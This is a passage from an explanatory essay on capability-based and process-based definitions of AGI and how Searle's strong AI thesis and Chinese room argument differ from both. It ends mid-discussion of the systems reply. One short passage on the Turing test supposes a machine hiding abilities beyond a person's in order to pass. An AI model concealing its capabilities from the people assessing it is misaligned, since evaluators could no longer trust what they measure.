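# Capability-based and process-based definitions of artificial general intelligence, and how Searle's strong AI differs from both

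## What "AGI" and "strong AI" mean, and the three questions behind them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad competence at roughly the human level or above. Narrow AI, by contrast, performs well only within one domain, such as chess. But Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer that IBM last updated in July 2026, find no consensus among researchers about what would qualify as AGI. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the term's familiarity creates an illusion of consensus among people whose goals differ.

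The philosopher John Searle introduced the older term, "strong AI", in 1980 for the thesis that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that the program explains how people understand them. Later writers used the term for a machine as capable as a person, which is close to what "AGI" now means. "Strong AI is impossible" can therefore mean different things depending on who wrote it. Wider use has not made "AGI" more precise either. When the head of NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither specified a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

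Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions about a machine as one: what it can do, how it does it, and whether it has a mind.

### Two calculators

Two pocket calculators could add whole numbers from 0 to 999 in different ways. One stores the sum of every possible pair in a table of a million entries and looks up each answer. The other adds the way children learn to at school. It adds the units, carries a one if they come to ten or more, then does the same for the tens and the hundreds. Someone who only presses the keys and reads the display cannot tell which is which.

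Capability is what a system can achieve on tasks under stated conditions, regardless of how it works inside. The two calculators have the same capability on sums of numbers up to 999, and anyone can check this without looking inside them, by giving them sums and marking the answers. But a difference in how two systems work can become a difference in capability when the tasks change. If the manufacturer extends both machines to four-digit numbers, the column calculator can keep using the same method, while the table calculator needs another 99 million entries.

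A system's process is the internal steps or organisation by which it produces its behaviour. The two calculators' processes have almost nothing in common. An observer can't tell this from correct answers alone, and has to open the case or find a test on which the two methods would give different results.

Whether either calculator has a mind is a separate question. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, wrote that his car and his adding machine "understand nothing". Facts about a machine's behaviour or mechanism, such as its correct sums or its circuit diagram, can't establish that conclusion without a view of what having a mind consists in. Searle's paper is mainly about intentionality, the property of mental states of being about something, as a belief about hamburgers is about hamburgers. Consciousness, or subjective experience, is a different property, and writers who ask whether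 an AI system has a mind may mean either.

Searle distinguished the process a machine uses from whether it has a mind, which are easy to confuse because both seem to concern the inside of the machine. Two machines can give the same output while operating on different formal principles, as the calculators do, but Searle said this was "not the point at all". He claimed that no formal principles, human-like or otherwise, would be enough for understanding.

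Definitions of AGI differ in which of these matters they treat as decisive. A capability-based definition depends only on what a system can achieve. A prominent example is Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, which grades systems by performance and generality. A process-based definition requires a certain kind of internal processing, such as human-like cognition. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) defend a process-based definition in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, but they allow that the rival definitions may be "answers to different questions posed in the same word". That seems right, and it means that people who agree on everything else about a system could still disagree about whether it is AGI.

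### Human-level and human-like

People often confuse "human-level" and "human-like" in the same way. A human-level system performs as well as humans, while a human-like system works the way humans do. Subasioglu and Subasioglu call the two properties "logically independent", and the calculators support this claim.

The table calculator is human-level at addition but not human-like. Its answers are as good as any person's, but nobody adds by looking up the answer among a million memorised sums. A column calculator with a fault that sometimes made it drop a carry would be the opposite case. It would still add the way people do, but less accurately than most adults.

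Both adjectives are incomplete. Bergmann and Downie ask of any definition based on human performance which tasks and which people it means, and "human-level" does not specify either. A bookkeeper and a ten-year-old, for example, set different standards for addition. "Human-like" needs a level of description, since the column calculator resembles a schoolchild only in the order of its steps. Artificial neural networks began as an attempt to imitate the brain, and they do consist of many simple connected units. But Bergmann and Downie point out that many of the most capable models use the transformer architecture, a network design that does not strictly copy any structure in the brain. Whether such a model counts as human-like depends on which features are compared and in how much detail.

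### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing published the best-known proposal for judging a machine by its behaviour. He thought the words "machine" and "think" were too hard to define, so he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a party game. In the version now known as the Turing test, a judge converses by text, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell it from a human. Using text keeps appearance and voice from affecting the judgement, and the judge never examines the machine's inner workings.

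The test measures a capability, the ability to converse as a person would. This is narrower than human-level performance in general, and in one respect the two conflict. A machine that multiplied ten-digit numbers instantly would reveal that it was not human, so to pass it might have to hide an ability that exceeds a person's. A machine might also produce the human-like replies the test requires by a process that is not human-like at all.

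Human judges are also unreliable. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by using simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Bergmann and Downie retell the story to explain why computer scientists no longer regard the Turing test as an adequate measure of AGI. ELIZA is evidence that people readily respond to a program as if it understood them, but it doesn't settle what a longer test with expert judges would show about a more capable machine.

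Whether passing fairly and repeatedly would mean that a machine has a mind is a separate question. The answer depends on one's theory of what a mind is, and two theories matter most here.

### Behaviourism and functionalism

Behaviourism is the theory that to have a mental state is to behave, or be disposed to behave, in certain ways. On this view, to believe that it is raining is to be disposed to pick up an umbrella, close the windows and answer "yes" if someone asks whether it is wet outside. A machine with all the relevant dispositions would have the belief, whatever was inside it. For a behaviourist, sufficiently thorough tests of behaviour would therefore also settle whether a machine has a mind.

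Functionalism is the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role among inputs, other internal states and outputs. For example, the belief that it is raining is whatever state typically results from seeing or hearing rain and, together with a wish to stay dry, leads a person to take an umbrella. Someone with the same belief who enjoys getting wet will leave the umbrella at home, so behaviourism cannot define the belief by a list of behaviours without mentioning the wish. Functionalists include internal states and their causal relations in the definition, so they can hold that two systems with identical outward behaviour differ mentally.

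The calculators illustrate which facts matter to functionalism. When a column comes to ten or more, the column calculator enters an internal state that adds one to the next column. This state might be the position of a gear in an old mechanical machine or a voltage in an electronic one. Its role is the same in both, so functionalism counts it as the same state. The table calculator gives the same sums but has no state with that role. Carrying a one is not a mental state, and functionalism does not imply that calculators have minds.

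A capability-based definition of AGI is not a functionalist one, though writers sometimes call it a "functional definition" because it concerns what a system does. The two calculators equally meet a functional definition of adding, even though they are in different states throughout by functionalist standards. Subasioglu and Subasioglu confuse the two ideas when they describe functionalism as a concern with what a system does and contrast it with phenomenology, a concern with what a system is. Their description fits a capability-based definition well enough, but it omits the internal states that distinguish functionalism from behaviourism.

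A capability-based definition of AGI differs from behaviourism, which is a claim about what mental states are. Someone can define AGI by performance without taking a view on that question.

### How the terms changed

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in September 1980, Searle distinguished "strong" AI from "weak" or "cautious" AI. He used "weak AI" for the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, for instance by letting psychologists state and test hypotheses more precisely. He had no objection to this view. Strong AI is the view that the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind, and that its program explains human cognition.

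The two adjectives thus described how much researchers were claiming, not how powerful their machines were. Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as one about a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant. Someone could hold the strong thesis about that program while admitting that it could do nothing else. Still, Searle's own usage was a little loose. His abstract also applies "strong AI" to any attempt to create intentionality artificially, so the term names a project as well as a thesis, and it could easily be extended to the machine that the project is meant to produce.

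The phrase "artificial general intelligence" dates from 1997 at the latest, when Gubrud used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. The paper warned that new manufacturing methods and advanced AI could destabilise relations between military powers. It defined artificial general intelligences as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can take over in essentially any phase of industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Gubrud's examples include running a mine, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle. He added that such systems might imitate the human brain but need not, and that they need not be "conscious".

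All three questions therefore figure in the earliest known definition of AGI, but Gubrud treated only capability as decisive. He mentioned complexity and speed, which concern the inside of the machine, but went on to write that what matters is whether the systems can replace human brains in such tasks. This was a natural choice for a student of arms races, because an automated arms factory is equally dangerous to its neighbours whether or not anything in it is conscious.

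Gubrud's phrase did not catch on at the time, and the term spread from a second, apparently independent coinage. In an August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalled that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". He thought this title too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out under that title, in 2005 according to Goertzel and in 2007 according to Bergmann and Downie. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

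Goertzel gave two reasons for not using the name "strong AI". Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly disparaging of systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and "strong AI" already had the meaning Searle had given it in philosophy. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was nevertheless using "strong AI" for more or less what Goertzel came to call AGI, and he avoided the first problem by making "narrow AI" the opposite term. When contrasted with "narrow", "strong" means broad and capable, and no longer concerns whether a system has a mind.

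Goertzel's summary of Searle contains a smaller slip. He described strong AI as the hypothesis that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume it has one, which is close to behaviourism. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, strong AI is a thesis about what follows from running the right program, and different programs can produce the same behaviour.

### Present usage

Current reference works differ on what "strong AI" means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* uses the term exactly as Searle did. Bergmann and Downie write that AGI and strong AI are "not mere synonyms": AGI refers to broad, human-level capability across tasks, and strong AI usually refers to consciousness or a true mind. This usage preserves the main distinction but changes Searle's 1980 definition in two ways. It treats strong AI as a kind of system instead of a thesis about programs,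 and it replaces understanding and other cognitive states with consciousness.

Other works merge the terms. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, goes furthest, using "AGI", "strong AI" and "superintelligence" all to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in every relevant domain. The meaning of "AGI" has also changed over time. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a 2026 *Scientific American* article, Musser writes that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning "has slipped".

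Larson (2023), in *Artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, an entry in an EBSCO reference collection, gives "strong AI" as another name for AGI and "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI. The entry also presents Searle's Chinese room, the thought experiment at the centre of his 1980 paper, as a well-known argument against the feasibility of AGI, which would follow if the terms were synonyms. But Searle was disputing whether anything in the room understood Chinese, not how well it performed. He stipulated that the room's answers were indistinguishable from those of a native Chinese speaker.

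## How a capability-based definition of AGI works

Under a capability-based definition, whether a machine counts as AGI depends on its results on tasks, not on whether it understands anything. To apply the definition, someone has to choose which tasks count, which people to compare the machine with, how well it must do against them, and how to combine its results on different tasks.

### A worked example with ten tasks

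Suppose testers give a system ten tasks and compare it on each with adults who have the relevant skill. A percentile of 80 means the system did at least as well as 80% of those adults, and a percentile of 50 means it matched the median adult.

| Task | System's percentile among skilled adults |
|---|---|
| Solving algebra problems | 95 |
| Writing a short program | 90 |
| Answering history questions | 85 |
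| Summarising a report | 80 |
| Translating a letter | 75 |
| Planning a trip | 60 |
| Reading a chart | 55 |
| Learning a new card game | 30 |
| Knowing when to ask for help | 20 |
| Recalling last week's instructions | 5 |

Whether a system counts as AGI under a capability-based definition can depend on what share of tasks it must match skilled adults on. For example, a system that matches the median skilled adult on seven out of ten tasks is AGI if the definition requires "most" tasks, meaning more than half, but not if it requires 80%.

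Other ways of combining the results give other answers. The system's average percentile is 59.5, so it passes a rule that requires an average of 50, because its high algebra score offsets its low memory score. It fails a rule that requires at least the median on every task. If the threshold is the 90th percentile instead of the median, the system meets it on only two tasks.

The system's rank also depends on which people it is compared with. Most adults can't write a program or translate a letter from a foreign language, so the system would rank higher on those tasks against randomly chosen adults than against specialists. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, gives a practical reason for comparing machines with skilled people: employers fill most jobs with specialists.

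The way the list divides up tasks can also change the verdict. Suppose the testers replace "writing a short program" with the same task in each of six programming languages, and the system does equally well in all of them. The list now has fifteen tasks, and the system reaches the median on twelve, or exactly 80%, so it passes the stricter rule even though its abilities haven't changed. A required percentage therefore means little until the list of tasks is fixed.

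### The Levels of AGI framework

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) reviewed nine earlier proposals before offering their own framework, Levels of AGI. They rejected the Turing test as insufficient because language models already pass some versions of it. They set aside Searle's strong AI because scientists have no agreed way to detect consciousness. They also doubted that AGI must resemble the brain, because transformers succeed without learning as people do. Gubrud's comparison of AGI with the brain's complexity might suggest such a requirement.

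Four of the other proposals concern breadth. Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, required a system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for intelligence as flexible, resourceful and reliable as a person's, and proposed five tests, including understanding a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Morris and colleagues replied that a system might pass all five and still not be general, and that the kitchen test requires a robot body. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, both AI researchers, argued that the language models of 2023 were already AGI because they could handle many topics, languages and kinds of task. Morris and colleagues agreed that breadth is essential but objected that a model that writes code or does mathematics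 unreliably does not perform well enough.

The remaining two proposals are economic. One is OpenAI's charter, and the other is a test from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. In the test, an AI system receives $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues liked that the task was realistic and involved many steps, but warned that aiming only at profit could encourage harmful behaviour.

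Morris's group used this review to draw up six principles for any definition of AGI. The first, "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes", implies that AGI need not think or understand in a human-like way, or be conscious. The second is that generality and performance both count, so neither an unbeatable chess program nor a chatbot that attempts every task but does them all badly would qualify. The third limits the definition to cognitive and metacognitive tasks. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, and the group includes in it learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They say physical skill adds to a system's generality but is not required.

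The fourth principle is to judge potential rather than deployment, so a system that could do a job counts even if the law prevents anyone from using it for that job. The fifth is ecological validity, which means that tests should resemble tasks people value in real life, even when such tests are harder to score. The sixth is to define a series of levels rather than a single endpoint, similar to the levels of driving automation that engineers and regulators use for cars.

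Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computations a trained network performs by examining its internals. In a footnote to the capability principle, Morris and colleagues write that advances in this research may make process-oriented metrics possible, and that these "may be relevant to future definitions of AGI". Their exclusion of process thus depends partly on what researchers can currently measure.

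The framework is a grid with performance on one dimension and generality on the other. Generality has two columns, one for narrow systems and one for general systems.

| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
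| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

The ratings describe the models of 2023. A later revision renamed Level 4, which was originally called "Virtuoso", and Todd notes that the 2025 update still recognised only emerging AGI. Level 1 compares systems with unskilled people, while Levels 2 and above compare them with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, the percentiles for English writing from Level 2 upwards refer only to people who are literate and fluent in English.

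The grid also shows how far apart other definitions are. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's threshold at Emerging AGI, those of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman at Competent AGI, and OpenAI's at Exceptional AGI. Two people who use the term "AGI" could therefore mean systems three levels apart.

It is unclear, though, whether the system in the ten-task example is a Competent AGI. A Competent AGI must reach the level of the median skilled adult on "most cognitive tasks", and the system does so on seven out of ten. But in discussing testing, Morris and colleagues expect the pass rate to be "a very high percentage", though probably below 100%. They do not fix a number, but seven out of ten would be low by that standard. They also leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory, and the system does badly at two metacognitive tasks, learning a new game and knowing when to ask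 for help.

They proposed no benchmark, or standard set of tests, to settle such cases. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* points out that the framework also lacks a way to establish how well humans do. Morris told the magazine that finding the right tasks remains "an active area of research".

Morris and colleagues described a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. To show that a system has not reached a level, testers need to find tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. Showing that it has reached the level is harder, because an untried task might always expose a failure. The group suggests that after enough testing, any remaining failures will be too unusual to matter in practice.

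A system's rating can also depend on who is using it. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. But they thought it might be only Competent in ordinary use, because most people couldn't write the prompts needed to get its best pictures. A claim about capability therefore has to state the conditions of the test.

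### Legg and Hutter's measure

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, avoids choosing a list of tasks by proposing a measure that covers every task a computer could in principle set. Legg, who had suggested the name "Artificial General Intelligence", went on to co-write the Levels of AGI paper sixteen years later. The measure starts from an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

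The agent is whatever is taking the test, and the environment is everything it interacts with. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter's example is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a more intelligent player will notice and change its guess.

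The measure adds up the agent's performance over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. An agent is any rule that takes the history of the interaction so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. The definition places no limits on how the agent works inside, so a person pressing buttons would count as one.
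- E is the set of environments. It contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. It is an expected value, an average over all the ways the interaction might go, because chance can affect the result.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a fixed reference computer. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them in a loop. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.
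- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The limit on total reward keeps every V between 0 and 1. It also avoids having to choose how much future rewards should count, and therefore how far ahead an agent should plan. A common alternative reduces a reward's value by a fixed percentage for every step of delay. If a reward loses 5% of its value per step, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. Whatever percentage is chosen, some task will require planning further ahead than it encourages.

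The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, and *Universal Intelligence* likewise favours agents that expect simple patterns, by giving simple environments more weight.

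A toy case with only three environments shows how the sum works.

| Complexity K | Weight 2^(−K) | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Agent A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.0125 = 0.5125, and agent B scores 0.25 + 0.175 + 0.0875 = 0.5125. Agent A almost masters the simplest environment and does badly in the others, while agent B does fairly well in all three. They tie because the simplest environment carries more weight than the other two combined. Many people would call B the more general agent, and with equal weights it would average 0.63 to A's 0.4.

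The tie also depends on the reference computer, since a program that is short on one machine may be longer on another. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine adds at most a constant number of bits, which is small for any reasonable choice. But a two-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of four. If the first environment had a complexity of 3 on another machine and the last had a complexity of 1, agent A would score 0.2125 and agent B 0.5875.

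The full measure covers infinitely many environments, and skill in just one of them adds very little to the score. Deep Blue would do extremely well at chess, but chess has a small weight because it is fairly complex, and Deep Blue could do almost nothing in other environments. According to *Universal Intelligence*, it would score lower than a crude learning program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, repeats that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. This ranking follows naturally if intelligence means generality rather than impressive performance.

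Nobody can calculate an agent's score exactly, because no program can compute K in every case. The length of any program that describes an environment is an upper limit on K. To establish the exact value, one must show that no shorter program gives the same description. Some of the shorter programs will run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them.

The impossibility also has a short proof. Suppose a program could compute K for any string. A programmer could add a few lines that search for the first string with a complexity above a billion bits and print it. The combined program would be far shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so no program can compute K for every string.

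Researchers can still approximate K, and could estimate an agent's score from a sample of environments. The measure specifies which tasks count and how to combine them, but it doesn't compare agents with people or set a threshold for AGI. To turn it into a definition of AGI, researchers would have to estimate a human score and decide how close to it a machine must come.

### OpenAI's charter and the contract with Microsoft

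OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in terms of economic work instead of a list of tasks, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is capability-based because it does not restrict how the systems work. It also requires them to be "highly autonomous", which presumably excludes a system that needs a person to direct each step.

The charter does not specify whether "most" work means most occupations, most hours or most wages, or whether the humans to beat are average workers or the best in each trade. Much valuable work is physical, but Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. They add that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value, and that a system may be able to do valuable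 work but not be put to use.

OpenAI has described AGI in different ways. Its page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out the charter's references to autonomy and economically valuable work. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 put less emphasis on AGI than the charter had.

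A contract that depends on AGI needs a more precise definition than a mission statement does. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows one such contract, between OpenAI and Microsoft, from its beginning in 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the definition of AGI determined who could sell the technology.

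In December 2024, the news site The Information reported how a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI. According to documents OpenAI gave to investors, AGI would exist only when OpenAI had developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

This is also formally a capability-based definition. It reduces the tasks to one, making money, and drops the comparison with people. The threshold comes from what OpenAI owed its investors and has no connection with intelligence. A narrow product could pass it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the iPhone as an example of a technology that earns billions without being generally intelligent. A broadly capable system could fail it if competitors with equally good systems forced prices down.

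The reported wording refers to an ability to generate profits, so someone would have had to judge a claim of AGI before the profits were earned. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In February 2026 they said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed.

OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced the present terms on 27 April. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, but up to a total cap, and these payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied. The inference is strong, because the announced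 terms set fixed dates for the licence and the payments and make neither depend on AGI.

### Ten domains from human psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of tasks from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities. They define AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". They describe this as human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level" AI, and leave out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge.

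To make the definition testable, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major intelligence tests for people follow in some form. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many tests and applying factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. Each group suggests an underlying ability. Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from these abilities, each of which contributes up to 10 points to a total score out of 100.

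| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
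| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a story read the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4, released in 2023, scores 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scores 57%. Most of the gain comes from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model gets any points for storing new long-term memories. When they published the paper in October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. As of August 2026, the project page for *A Definition of AGI* listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

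The paper specifies tasks and gives examples, but it does not provide a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Graders can use the best tests available at the time and rephrase questions, which makes it harder for a company to raise a model's score by training it on the answers. The drawback is that two competent graders may give the same system different scores.

The total also depends on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, but say other weights could be reasonable. If long-term memory storage counted double and the total were rescaled to 100, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 52%. If general knowledge and mathematics counted double instead, with the same rescaling, its score would rise to about 63%.

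A total score can also hide a serious weakness. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory storage would score 90% but have what Hendrycks and colleagues call a form of "amnesia". They therefore recommend reporting all ten domain scores along with the total. The problem doesn't arise at 100%, their threshold for AGI, because a system needs full marks in every domain to reach it. This threshold makes their definition far stricter than a rule about "most tasks", and stricter than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. They explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered all the tested abilities, and many people with a university degree have not.

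The definition measures performance in every domain, but its list of domains comes from the study of human minds. Factor analysis shows which abilities vary together among people, and a machine's abilities need not group in the same way. Someone who can pass a demanding exam can usually do many related things that the exam doesn't test. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that a machine with a similar score may not be able to do them. Morris and colleagues had a related worry that psychometric tests may lack construct validity when used on computers, meaning that they may not measure what their users take them to measure.

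Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that a machine can get a human-like result by other means, and they call some of these workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a long record of earlier conversations before answering each question, or search a database for the relevant passage. They object that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated information. This objection concerns capability, since a long enough test would expose the failure.

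They also write that searching a database is no substitute for the integrated memory that genuine learning requires. But suppose a system with a good database could answer every question about last week as well as a person could, and use what it found equally well. A grader who looked only at performance would have to give it full marks for memory. Withholding marks because the system had looked the answers up would mean applying a process-based definition.

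## Searle's strong AI thesis and the Chinese room argument

Searle's best-known argument assumes that a machine fully meets a capability-based standard. He imagined a program that answered questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker, and argued that a computer running it would not understand any Chinese.

Searle rejected both claims of strong AI, that the right program makes a computer literally understand and that the program explains human understanding, although the phrase "Searle's strong AI" can suggest that he believed them. He quoted the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1963 that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as human cognition.

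### Schank's story program

Searle used Schank's program as his example because he knew it better than other work of its kind. Schank's group wanted to simulate people's ability to answer questions about things a story leaves out. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, most people will say he didn't. In another story, the man is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip, and people will say he ate it.

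The program gave the same answers. It filled the gaps using a "script" that Schank's group had stored in it, a representation of what people know about restaurants. According to Searle, supporters of strong AI made both of their claims about such a program. He said in a note that he was not attributing these claims to Schank himself.

Schank wrote in 1978 that his program understood stories. He meant that it could build a chain of linked concepts representing what happened in the story, according to his definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* (David Cole, revised October 2024). This is a much more modest claim than the one Searle attacked. By 2015 Schank held that no computer could understand what people told it.

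Searle's argument doesn't depend on the details of Schank's program. He thought it applied equally to ELIZA, SHRDLU and any other computer simulation of human mental life.

### Inside the room

Searle suggested that one way to test a theory of the mind is to ask what it would be like if one's own mind worked as the theory describes. He therefore imagined himself doing the computer's job. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him batches of Chinese symbols, with rules in English for handling them. They have names for the batches and the rules, but he doesn't know these names.

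| What the man has in front of him | What the people outside call it |
|---|---|
| A first batch of Chinese symbols | The script |
| A second batch, which the rules tell him how to match with the first | The story |
| A third batch, which the rules tell him how to match with the first two | The questions |
| The symbols that the rules tell him to send back | The answers |
| The rules in English | The program |

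The rules identify symbols only by their shapes, which is all Searle meant by calling the symbols "formal". Given the story about the burnt hamburger, the man might send out the Chinese for "No, he didn't eat it" without knowing that the symbols concern a restaurant or that anyone has asked him a question.

The people outside also send him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Eventually he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his Chinese answers are as convincing as his English ones. Nobody reading his answers could tell that he understands the English stories but not the Chinese ones.

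The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument with two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it comes to understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. It follows that strong AI is false. The first premise covers any system because strong AI holds that understanding depends on the program alone, so a single case of running the program without understanding Chinese is enough to refute the thesis.

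Searle also concluded that Schank's computer understands nothing. This conclusion needs a further premise, because a computer might understand for some reason other than its program. Searle supplied one by claiming that the computer "has nothing more than I have" when he handles the Chinese symbols.

Searle was more cautious about whether programs explain human understanding. Supporters of strong AI might say that when he understands an English story, he is only doing more of the symbol manipulation he does with the Chinese one. Searle found this incredible but wrote that he had not shown it to be false. Even if the Chinese room argument shows that running a program is not enough for understanding, running one might still be part of it. He accepted this as an "empirical possibility" but said nobody had given any reason to believe it.

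Some critics told Searle that understanding comes in degrees. He agreed, noting that he understood French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he thought his argument needed only clear cases. He wrote that his understanding of German was partial, while the computer's was "zero".

### The systems reply

The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not. The system consists of the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols. On this view, the man is like a computer's central processor, which carries out instructions but which nobody expects to understand anything by itself.

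A chess example makes this idea seem less strange. In the 1940s Turing wrote a chess program for what he called a "paper machine", a person who follows written instructions one step at a time. That person need not know the rules of chess, or even that the symbols stand for moves. An opponent in the next room would still be playing against something, plausibly the person and the instructions together.

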